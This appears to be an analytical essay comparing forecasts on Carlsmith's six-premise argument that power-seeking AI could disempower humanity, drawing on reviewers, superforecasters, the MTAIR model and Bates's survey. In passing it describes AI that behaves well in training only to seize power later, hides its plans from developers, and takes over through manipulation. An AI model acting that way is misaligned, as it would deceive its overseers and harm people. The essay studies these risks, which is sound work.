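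Another example is a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Nearly every route requires the engine, so nearly any goal for the car's movements would favour turning it on. Trainers could still teach the car to leave the engine off by penalising it whenever it turns the engine on. Giving the car more possible speeds would greatly increase the number of routes that need the engine, without making the training harder. Garfinkel also thinks human ambition is weak evidence about AI, because violence and manipulation often helped our ancestors to reproduce, while trainers would almost never reward an AI for murder.

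Carlsmith replies that he worries less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour from a system that is behaving well only to gain power later. The difference between 15% and 40% seems to come largely from how likely each of them thinks such deception is.

Thorstad wanted a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to seek power. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that other researchers have offered in support of the idea. Such doubts support a low probability, but they don't explain why it should be 0.1% rather than 5%, and whether alignment ranks first by ratio depends on that choice. Wallace, who gave 30%, suspects that anyone who understands how to build such systems will also understand a good deal about their goals. He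 also doubts that developers will teach those goals through anything as crude as training data.

At the other extreme, Soares thinks alignment only has to be too hard to solve between when the first team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. He does not expect it to be the hardest technical problem humanity has faced. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code will have no bugs, and points out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet they invented condoms. Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution weak, because evolution wasn't intelligently trying to prevent that outcome. He also expects developers to spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn what the real problems are.

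Soares thinks much of the disagreement is about the premise's last requirement, that misaligned systems look attractive enough to deploy. He expects companies and governments to deploy systems even when they look bad. Developers might find a system planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer show, or they might deploy a questionable system because a foreign state has stolen a copy and already deployed it. Carlsmith can easily imagine the theft, but he thinks the head of an AI company who saw plans to kill everyone would react with much more alarm. Nanda, who gave alignment difficulty 70%, similarly thought the report treated deployment too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and paid too little attention to people's biases.

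A good part of the spread on the misalignment step therefore comes from different views of how competent institutions are. Those views also affect the later premises, though not necessarily in the same direction. Anonymous 1 gave 80% to alignment difficulty but only 10% to high-impact failures, because they were optimistic that early accidents would warn people in time.

### Reasons for the disempowerment figures

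The reviewers who gave very low answers on this premise explained them the least. Thorstad (0.5%) was sceptical that humans would lose power permanently. Anonymous 2 (far below 1%) suggested that people's misuse of AI might provide early warnings and prompt corrections.

Aschenbrenner, at 20%, argues that human society already contains powerful agents with bad or narrow aims, such as the Chinese state and Amazon, and that competition between them keeps each one in check. He expects many AI systems to exist at the same time, so people could use some to fight others, and he thinks alignment is unlikely to fail in all of them at once in the same way. He says governments could also cut off a dangerous system's supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres. He adds that societies tend to be too cautious about new technology, and cites regulators who suspended a Covid vaccine over very rare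 side effects.

Carlsmith replies that competition among misaligned systems would protect people only if people could keep up with them. He points to chimpanzees, which have lost nearly all power to humans as a group, even though humans constantly compete with one another and no single human has taken over the world. He also sees an obvious reason why many systems might fail together, which is that nobody may have worked out how to align any of them.

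Soares reaches 95% partly because he thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If so, a system that satisfies premise 4 will usually satisfy premise 5. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with Covid-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. Carlsmith finds the example fairly convincing, but points to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He agrees with Soares that the two premises may be more closely linked than he had assumed in his own figures, and had been thinking of revising premise 5 for that reason.

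Garfinkel had trouble with the same boundary. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or the collapse of one very valuable company, and these would require very different kinds of misalignment. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. The spread in estimates for premises 4 and 5 therefore depends partly on what kind of damage each reviewer had in mind.

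### Does a chain of conditions bias the estimates?

Soares and Lifland both think the form of the questions makes people's overall probabilities too low. Soares calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain and answer around 50% at each step, the product will be about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two numbers, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

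He thinks conditional probabilities should often become more extreme along the chain. If the first few steps of an argument have come true, whatever made them come true may well make the remaining ones likely too. He suspected he had not fully allowed for this himself, and tested it by answering both versions of the argument. His total was 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

Two other reviewers report something similar. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel says he was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4% and would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but his stated total is 65%. He says his real view is more pessimistic than the product, partly because of this fallacy. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he too thought a downward bias was possible.

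Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many conditions and survival as requiring only one lucky break. One could instead say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. If these conditions had illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%.

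In his version of the objection, Lifland compares the problem to a board game, where good players look for positions that almost guarantee a win. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead people to consider whether one dangerous system would succeed, and so to underweight how many companies and governments could build another. If safety requires all of them to behave well, very high probabilities for some premises may be right.

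Carlsmith replies to Soares that some arguments really do need many things to happen together, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, and that a forecaster should multiply the probabilities in such cases. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument into parts that are really separate. In his view, the AI argument has at least two or three such parts, because powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem and people have to fail to solve it. He also doubts that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions to survive. He tells Lifland that asking about good outcomes would bring in human misuse of AI and other dangers outside the report's scope. Lifland accepts the point about scope but still thinks it important to know which situations would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

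If Soares and Lifland are right, the bias also affects the comparison between premises, and how much depends on the measure. Suppose two people's considered probabilities for disempowerment are 99% and 30%, but the first answers 90% to avoid sounding overconfident. The ratio falls only from 3.3 to 3.0 and the difference from 69 points to 60, but the difference in log-odds falls from 5.4 to 3.0. Log-odds would therefore understate the disagreement on any premise where pessimists held back, which seems most likely for the premises about failures and disempowerment. If optimists avoided answers near zero, that would reduce the ratio a great deal and the difference in points very little.

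Shared causes make it even harder to assign the disagreement to one premise. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered every question, the logarithms of the answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment have a correlation of 0.74. People who expect institutions to handle AI badly have a reason to give high answers to both, so the 25% shares of the two premises partly measure the same disagreement. Carlsmith thinks a good version of the argument would make such shared causes separate premises, and Nanda wanted a separate question about early warnings. The questionnaire had no separate questions about institutional competence or early warnings.

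## Where did superforecasters part from the report's author?

The superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's report put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, while he put it at 5%. But they gave higher probabilities than he did to the premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their total is lower entirely because of the last three premises, and mostly because of disempowerment.

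### How Good Judgment ran the study

Open Philanthropy agreed to a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the reviews. The contract also covered forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how likely it is to cause human extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions independently. Good Judgment labelled ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and change their answers. Others who had not written reviews also joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast, so the aggregate reflects a larger group than the original 21.

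### The aggregate beside Carlsmith's figures

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the superforecasters' aggregate probabilities with Carlsmith's own from 2021. Multiplying the premise probabilities in each set gives two products, and the last column below shows each premise's share of the gap between them.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Points | Log-odds | Share of gap |
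|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 | 15 | 0.77 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 10 | 0.81 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.5 | 18 | 0.73 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 40 | 1.72 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 35 | 2.54 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 55 | 3.35 | 27% |

Superforecasters and the report's author disagree most about disempowerment, by a wide margin, when the gap between their estimates is measured as a ratio. When it is measured in percentage points or log-odds, they disagree most about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Alignment difficulty ranks fourth by ratio and in percentage points, and last in log-odds.

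The direction of the disagreement on alignment is easy to get wrong. An automatic summary posted under Carlsmith's article listed alignment difficulty among the premises that superforecasters rated lower than Carlsmith did, and Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, corrected it.

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.14% and the superforecasters' medians to 0.21%, a 24.6-fold difference. Measured in natural logarithms, the disempowerment premise accounts for 65% of that gap (2.08 of 3.20). The superforecasters gave higher answers than Carlsmith on the first three premises, so those premises have negative shares. The last three premises alone would have produced a 49-fold gap, which the first three halve.

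Agreement on alignment difficulty would have left the two sides further apart on the total. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise, their product would have fallen to 0.14% and the gap would have grown to a factor of 36. If Carlsmith had accepted their figures for the first three premises, his total would have doubled to about 10%.

The running products show where they part:

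| Premises assumed true so far | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 21% | 42% |
| 1 to 4 | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 1 to 5 | 5.4% | 0.52% |
| 1 to 6 | 5.1% | 0.21% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance that misaligned AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree more about the chance that such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith puts at 40% and the superforecasters put at 5%.

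### The individual forecasts

People gave the answers below individually in September 2022. All figures are percentages, and the last two rows compare the medians at that stage with the May 2023 aggregate.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80 | 90 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000009 |
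| Expert 2 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 98 | 7.7 |
| Expert 4 | 67.5 | 72 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Expert 5 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 12 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Expert 6 | 9 | 95 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 95 | 0.04 |
| Expert 7 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 20 | 33 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Expert 8 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 50 | 0.000002 |
| Expert 9 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Expert 10 | 91.5 | 89 | 49 | 0.054 | 29 | 78 | 0.1 |
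| Non-expert 1 | 60 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 98 | 5 |
| Non-expert 2 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 95 | 0.1 |
| Non-expert 3 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 60 | 1 | 95 | below 1 |
| Non-expert 4 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Non-expert 5 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Non-expert 6 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 99 | 12 |
| Non-expert 7 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 0.5 |
| Non-expert 8 | 15 | 20 | blank | 5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5, or 5 | well below 0.5 |
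| Non-expert 9 | 90 | 99 | 50 | 15 | 1 | 75 | 0.1 |
| Non-expert 10 | 90 | 82 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 20, or around 0 |
| Non-expert 11 | 35 | 85 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 99 | 0.3 |
| Median, working alone | 67.5 | 85 | 50 | 30 | 13.5 | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| Aggregate, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Carlsmith used his judgement for some entries. Expert 10 gave a set of forecasts for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. He also replaced several 0.01% entries for Non-expert 8 because he thought the text of the review supported different answers.

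Between September and May, the median moved away from Carlsmith's figure on every premise, while the median total moved towards his, from 0.3% to 1%. The discussion may have caused these changes, but the group also gained members, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months. Disempowerment already had the largest ratio to Carlsmith's figure in September, at 3.0. In percentage points, high-impact failures had the largest difference then, at 35, and the catastrophe premise had the largest only later.

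### How far the superforecasters disagreed with one another

The next table compares the upper and lower quartiles of the answers from the 20 people who gave a definite figure for every premise. The shares of the spread in their products also exclude Expert 2, whose answer of 0% has no logarithm.

| Premise | Quartiles | Ratio | Points | Log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% to 90% | 2.6 | 55 | 2.82 | 0% |
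| Incentives | 70% to 95% | 1.4 | 25 | 2.10 | −2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 39% to 70% | 1.8 | 31 | 1.28 | 3% |
| High-impact failures | 6% to 50% | 8.3 | 44 | 2.75 | 45% |
| Disempowerment | 1% to 29% | 29 | 28 | 3.71 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 20% to 98% | 4.9 | 78 | 5.28 | 21% |

The superforecasters disagreed most with one another about the same premises on which their aggregate differs most from Carlsmith's figures. The spread is again largest for disempowerment when measured as a ratio, and for catastrophe when measured in percentage points or log-odds. Alignment difficulty has the smallest spread in log-odds and the second smallest as a ratio. A few answers on that premise were as extreme as 5% or 100%, but half were between roughly 40% and 70%.

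The high-impact failures premise has the largest share only because Expert 8 gave it a probability of 0.001%. Without Expert 8, the shares are 39% for disempowerment, 33% for catastrophe, 21% for high-impact failures and 9% for alignment difficulty.

On the catastrophe premise, nine of the 20 superforecasters answered 95% or more, seven answered 20% or less, and nobody answered between 20% and 50%. This split makes the median unstable. If two people had moved from above 75% to below 50%, the September median would have dropped from 76.5% to 50% or lower. The aggregate of 40% is therefore weak evidence of what a typical superforecaster thought.

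The camps partly match Good Judgment's labels. Among these 20 people, the median for catastrophe was 20% for AI experts and 96.5% for non-experts. The experts' median was also higher for alignment difficulty (65%, against 40%) and lower for high-impact failures (13.5%, against 45%). With ten people in each group, chance could explain some of this, but the experts' doubts about catastrophe don't seem to have come from confidence that alignment would be easy.

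### Why the figures for failures and disempowerment are low

Seven superforecasters gave alignment difficulty 60% or more, and six of those seven gave high-impact failures 40% or less. Expert 8 was the most extreme, giving alignment difficulty 100% and high-impact failures 0.001%. Someone can hold both views by expecting developers to refuse to deploy the misaligned systems, the systems to rarely meet situations in which they seek power, or people to stop them before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. A low answer on disempowerment depends on people being able to recover from damage on that scale. Two earlier reviewers, Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1, had argued for similar kinds of correction.

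The forecasters differed over when they expected the danger to end. Expert 6 gave 2% to high-impact failures and 50% to disempowerment, whereas Non-expert 3 gave 60% and 1%. Multiplying each pair gives 1% and 0.6%, so the two nearly agree on how likely a misaligned system is to disempower humanity, despite disagreeing sharply about each step. Part of the spread on premises 4 and 5 therefore reflects disagreement about whether people would regain control before or after a very costly failure.

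In a different study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The sceptics' most important cruxes tended to concern the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's tended to concern alignment. The sceptics' cruxes are consistent with doubt about whether AI systems would have the means and the tendency to take over, but they can't explain any particular answer in the Good Judgment study.

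### Did the six-step format lower the total?

Soares worried that a long chain of premises lowers the overall probability, so Good Judgment added a question about this "multi-stage fallacy". Good Judgment asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly and, if so, in which direction.

The stated totals in the table give some indication of how much this mattered. For 13 of the 21 people, the total matches the product to within rounding, so many of them may simply have multiplied. Four gave totals that clearly differ from their products:

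| Forecaster | Product of six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Expert 9 | 0.41% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four differences are in the direction the fallacy would produce, and two are very large. Expert 4 answered 7%, 5% and 6% on the last three premises, then gave a total of 5%. These numbers make much more sense as overall probabilities of failure, disempowerment and catastrophe than as conditional ones. Expert 9's answers of 40%, 15% and 10%, with a total of 15%, look similar. If these two experts gave overall probabilities, their low answers on the last two premises greatly exaggerate their disagreement with Carlsmith. Some of the other very low answers on the catastrophe premise may have the same cause.

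The group's direct estimate of 1% is also nearly five times the product of its medians on the separate questions. This does not prove that the format biased anyone, because the product of the medians can differ from the median total even if every individual multiplies correctly. In September, the product of the medians was instead higher than the median total (0.9% versus 0.3%).

Still, the choice between 1% and 0.2% affects the ranking of the premises. If the entire error lies in the answer on disempowerment, that answer would have to be 24% instead of 5% for the product to reach 1%. Carlsmith's 40% would then be 1.7 times the superforecasters' answer instead of 8 times, and high-impact failures would have the largest ratio. Disempowerment's lead is therefore less secure than a ratio of 8 suggests, although no such correction would make alignment difficulty a reason for the superforecasters'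 lower total.

### Why 80% for APS systems but 40% for AGI?

In the May 2023 aggregate, AGI had a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The timelines premise also has a 2070 deadline, but its probability in the same exercise was 80%.

The two questions set different thresholds. An APS system only has to outperform the best humans at some tasks, whereas AGI usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The timelines premise also requires only that APS systems be possible and affordable to build, while the AGI question is about whether AGI will exist. If any AGI would also count as an APS system, the two answers imply that AGI has a 50% chance of existing by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then. Carlsmith agrees that the answers are technically compatible but leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large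 gap.

If the forecasters' considered probability for the timelines premise were closer to 40%, they would be more sceptical of it than Carlsmith, and the gap between the products would double to a factor of 49. Timelines would account for about 12% of that gap, and disempowerment still for more than half.

The forecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, more than twice their direct estimate of catastrophe by 2070. The later deadline could explain the higher figure, but so could asking them one question about the outcome instead of several about the steps.

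### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little in response to the results. The written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did. He was also unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' estimates on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

He is particularly reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on premise 6, because he regards it as largely a question of philosophy and ethics. Two people could expect the same future, in which humans have permanently lost power to AI systems, and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. A record of predicting events gives little reason to trust someone's judgement on that. Without premise 6, the gap between the products falls from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10. Disempowerment then accounts for 89% of the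 gap and high-impact failures for 41%, while the first three premises offset 30%. In percentage points, high-impact failures becomes the most disputed premise.

Carlsmith gives two reasons for taking the superforecasters' numbers seriously even where their arguments don't persuade him. First, he would have raised his own probabilities if theirs had been higher, so to be consistent he must lower them when theirs are lower. The change can be small, because he thinks he would have predicted that their figures would be lower than his. Second, he suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give to considerations that everyone already knows. That is hard to settle by argument, and good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there.

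Later evidence shows that superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this concerns a different part of the argument. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on four AI benchmarks whose results are now known. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts in the field. This is a reason to doubt low forecasts on timelines. But in the Good Judgment study, superforecasters were already more confident than Carlsmith about timelines, and the benchmark results don't test whether people could regain control after a trillion dollars of damage.

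## What do the models and surveys built on the six premises add?

Two later projects also put numbers on a chain of premises. The MTAIR project mapped the whole debate and then built a working model from the reviewers' figures, while Bates surveyed new people about a modified set of premises. Only Bates's survey provides evidence about people who hadn't reviewed Carlsmith's report, and it gives the clearest sign so far that people disagree more about disempowerment than about alignment.

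### The MTAIR map and its plans for experts

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk in 2019. The MTAIR team expanded it into an influence diagram using Analytica, a program for building decision models out of boxes and arrows. Each box holds a disputed claim or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one box to another means that someone's answer to the first should affect their answer to the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. One box, for example, is about whether very capable AI will behave as an agent. This affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how quickly its abilities might grow, and that affects the chance of a catastrophe.

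The team planned to collect probabilities from experts for these boxes. The software would then draw random values many times and calculate how likely each kind of catastrophe was. Users could replace any expert's figure with their own.

Very little of this elicitation seems to have happened. When the team described its plans in 2021, it had tested its methods internally but not yet on outside experts. The main method was pile sorting, which anthropologists use to learn how people organise a subject. Participants sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices as they go. The team wanted to know whether experts meant the same thing by a term before asking any of them for a probability. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, mentions in its abstract a literature review, "engagement with experts" and software that can take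 in probability estimates, but not a panel of experts who supplied any.

The map still helps show what kind of disagreement each premise involves. The team separated differences in people's basic picture of the problem from differences in a number. In its example of the first kind, some people think AI will be aligned by default, and others think that almost no possible AI systems are aligned. In its example of the second, one person might give 50% to superintelligent AI by 2030, and another might be 90% sure that it won't arrive before 2050. If this is right, two people's probabilities for alignment difficulty may be harder to compare than their probabilities for timelines, even when the gap between them is the same size.

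### What the 2023 model does

In 2023 members of the project published a smaller model that runs in a web browser and uses Carlsmith's six premises instead of the large map. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider, and the model multiplies the six probabilities. Users can also load the answers of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, or a distribution that represents how much those reviewers differ.

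To get this distribution, the model converts the reviewers' answers on a premise to log-odds and calculates their variance. It then centers a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance on the median reviewer's answer and converts the result back to probabilities. This produces a logit-normal distribution, which stays between 0% and 100% however far apart the answers are.

The model's curves are fitted in log-odds, but its charts use a percentage scale, which compresses differences near 100%. The charts can therefore make reviewers seem to disagree a great deal about timelines, where answers are spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%, and hardly at all about the catastrophe premise, where answers are bunched near 100%. The next table gives the standard deviation of the log-odds, which sets the width of each fitted curve, for the nine reviewers who gave a definite figure for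 every premise.

| Premise | All nine | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Incentives | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Alignment difficulty | 2.61 | 1.04 |
| High-impact failures | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Disempowerment | 2.41 | 1.48 |
| Catastrophe | 1.49 | 1.44 |

On this measure, the nine reviewers disagree less about timelines than about any other premise. The model's flatter curve may come from reviewers outside this group. Adding Wallace's 10%, Soares's 85% and Anonymous 2's "over 99%" raises the standard deviation for timelines to 1.74, close to the value of about 1.7 at which a logit-normal distribution centred on 50% is almost flat.

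Alignment difficulty has the widest curve, but only because of Thorstad's extreme answer. Without it, alignment difficulty falls to fifth place and disempowerment moves into first, very slightly ahead of high-impact failures and catastrophe. One extreme answer has a large effect because the model widens the whole bell curve to fit it. The curve for alignment then includes many more answers around 10% or 20% than the reviewers gave.

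The fitted curves summarise answers that Open Philanthropy had already collected, so they add no new evidence about what people think. If alignment ranks first in both the reviews and the model, that counts as one finding. Another setting in the model applies the same variance to all six premises, which removes the differences between them.

The model adds a possible source of disagreement that the six premises leave out. It lets visitors weigh Carlsmith's argument against more general considerations, such as how often people have wrongly predicted catastrophes or how badly past forecasts of new technology have turned out. Someone might find no fault with any premise and still distrust the conclusion, because long, abstract arguments often fail in ways nobody foresees. If a questionnaire covers only the premises, they can express that distrust only by lowering one or more of their answers,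 and the choice of which to lower may be arbitrary.

Project members who discussed the model at a workshop also found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge, because they had to average over very different futures. In some, people already have aligned systems to defend them or have reacted strongly to earlier accidents, while in others a misaligned system becomes powerful too quickly for anyone to respond. The members also thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural halfway point for several of the takeovers they imagined, including a quiet one that relies on manipulation and economic pressure.

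### Why uncertainty lowers the median of a product

Suppose an argument has two premises, and a forecaster gives each a 50% probability. The product is 25%. Now suppose she is unsure of both figures and thinks each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%.

The median falls because low values have a bigger effect on a product than high ones. Replacing a probability of 50% with 90% multiplies the product by 1.8, while replacing it with 10% divides the product by 5. Raising a 50% probability can at most double the product, but lowering it can shrink the product by any factor.

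The mean stays the same because of the definition of covariance:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + Cov(x, y)

Here E stands for the mean. If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each one is. In the 2023 model, adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's own six figures lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moves. (It falls very slightly, because the model holds the median of each premise fixed and not its mean.)

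Whether extra uncertainty raises or lowers the median chance of survival depends on how the argument is worded. If we list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, extra uncertainty lowers it, so we can't conclude that the world is safer when we know less about it.

This effect mattered for Sandberg and colleagues' study of the Drake equation because they asked how likely it was that the number of detectable civilisations is below one, which depends on how much of the distribution lies at its low end. Someone who wants the probability of an AI catastrophe but is unsure which set of premise probabilities is right should instead take the mean of the catastrophe probabilities across the possible sets.

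### From 9% to 1%

The reviewers' median total in the model is 9.15%. It falls to about 1% when the model replaces their answers with fitted curves.

The 9.15% is hard to match with the published totals. The nine complete sets of answers have a median total of 3.5%. But multiplying the median answers to the six premises gives 9.6%, so the model's figure may be a similar product.

These two methods would agree if the reviewers ranked in the same order on every premise. The middle reviewer would then give the median answer each time, and the product of her answers would be the product of the medians. With correlations that strong, the median wouldn't fall, however far apart the reviewers were. But their order changes a lot from one premise to the next. Anonymous 1, for example, gave the lowest answer of the nine on high-impact failures and the second highest on disempowerment.

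The model treats the premises as fully independent, which alone makes little difference to the median. If we draw each answer at random from one of the nine reviewers, the median product is roughly 3%. The rest of the fall probably comes from the shape of the fitted curves and from which reviewers' answers the model includes.

Independence matters much more for the mean and the extremes. If we multiply each reviewer's own six answers, the nine products have a mean of 11.2%. With independent draws the mean is half that, 5.6%, because one reviewer's high answers are no longer multiplied with each other. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers multiply to 44% and 30% because both gave high answers to all six premises, and independent draws rarely produce a set like that. According to the fitted model, half of all experts would put the total below 1%, and one in 20 would put it above 27%. Of the twelve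 actual reviewers, four gave a total below 1% and three gave one above 27%.

Assuming that the premises are independent is also a problem for anyone using the model to find out which premise drives the disagreement, because it treats disputes about alignment difficulty and disempowerment as unrelated. Answers on these two premises are positively correlated even when Thorstad is excluded, which suggests that they partly reflect the same underlying optimism or pessimism.

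### Bates's survey

Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, ran his survey in 2022 for an essay contest. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody invents AGI, and Bates changed Carlsmith's questions to fit that estimate.

His questions refer to AGI instead of APS systems and have no 2070 deadline. Respondents gave the year they expected AGI to be invented, then judged the later steps assuming it exists. Seven of the 42 expected it after 2070 and three in 2070 exactly, but their other answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. He also added a step on whether people would refrain from deliberately giving AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity.

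His version of premise 4 is much weaker than Carlsmith's. It requires only that the AGI encounter "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage, not that it go on to do a trillion dollars' worth. Respondents therefore had more to consider when they answered on disempowerment (premise 5), such as whether the system would use its power at all. This could have moved some of the disagreement that Carlsmith's reviewers expressed on premise 4 to premise 5.

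The averages below are geometric means of the odds, converted back to probabilities. The last column gives each question's share of the gap between the two products.

| Question | All 42 | 14 experts | Ratio | Points | Log-odds | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | 1.02 | 2.1 | 0.58 | −5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% | 1.04 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 8% |
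| No deliberately catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 1.11 | 6.8 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Exposure to high-impact inputs | 85.1% | 85.9% | 1.01 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% | 1.33 | 18.9 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 1.04 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 1.58 | 10.9 | | |

On every measure, the experts differ from the full sample most on disempowerment. Alignment difficulty accounts for only 8% of the gap between the products. The table understates the difference between experts and non-experts because the full sample includes the 14 experts. If everyone answered both questions, the averages for the other 28 people would be about 46% for disempowerment and 71% for alignment difficulty. Experts and non-experts would then be 30 points apart on whether an AI system would take power from humanity, but only about 4 points apart on whether alignment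 is hard.

Bates concluded that there was no point in trying to persuade the non-experts that alignment would be tricky, because they already thought so.

These are differences between group averages, though, and two groups can have the same average while their members disagree strongly. The respondents called themselves experts and were volunteers from online forums where AI risk is a popular subject. Someone who thinks alignment is easy may be less likely to spend time there. Bates adds that people are more likely to become experts on AI risk if it worries them, which could explain why the experts' total is higher. The survey had no other exclusions that would affect one question much more than another, but he did change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that he could calculate odds. An answer of 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than one of 100%.

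### The 1.6% headline

Bates then applied the method that Sandberg and colleagues had used for the Drake equation. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each question, multiplied the answers to get the risk of catastrophe in one "possible world", and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and at least 50% in about 5% of them. His headline figure was 1.6%, the risk corresponding to the geometric mean of the odds.

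Readers' main criticism was that he should have used the ordinary mean of the 5,000 products, which was 9.65%. If a person thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $25.50 to her. If she used the geometric mean of the odds instead, she would value the ticket at about $9 and turn down good bets.

The geometric mean of odds has done well at combining several people's forecasts, and he defended it on that ground. But his essay describes the products as worlds we might be living in, and in that case the arithmetic mean gives the probability of catastrophe. In his replies he said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the shape of the distribution than about any single number.

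The headline figure is also sensitive to a few respondents. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to around 7%.

Another reader objected that random draws ignore the correlations between a person's answers. He replied by comparing the simulated worlds with the products of each respondent's own answers. The arithmetic mean of the respondents' own products was 17.3%, against about 9.6% for the simulated worlds. The geometric means differed much less, at 2.3% and 1.6%, and some of that difference came from unanswered questions. Random mixing also cuts the arithmetic mean roughly in half among Carlsmith's reviewers. In both groups, people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others.

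### Is alignment or containment the better sign of a safe world?

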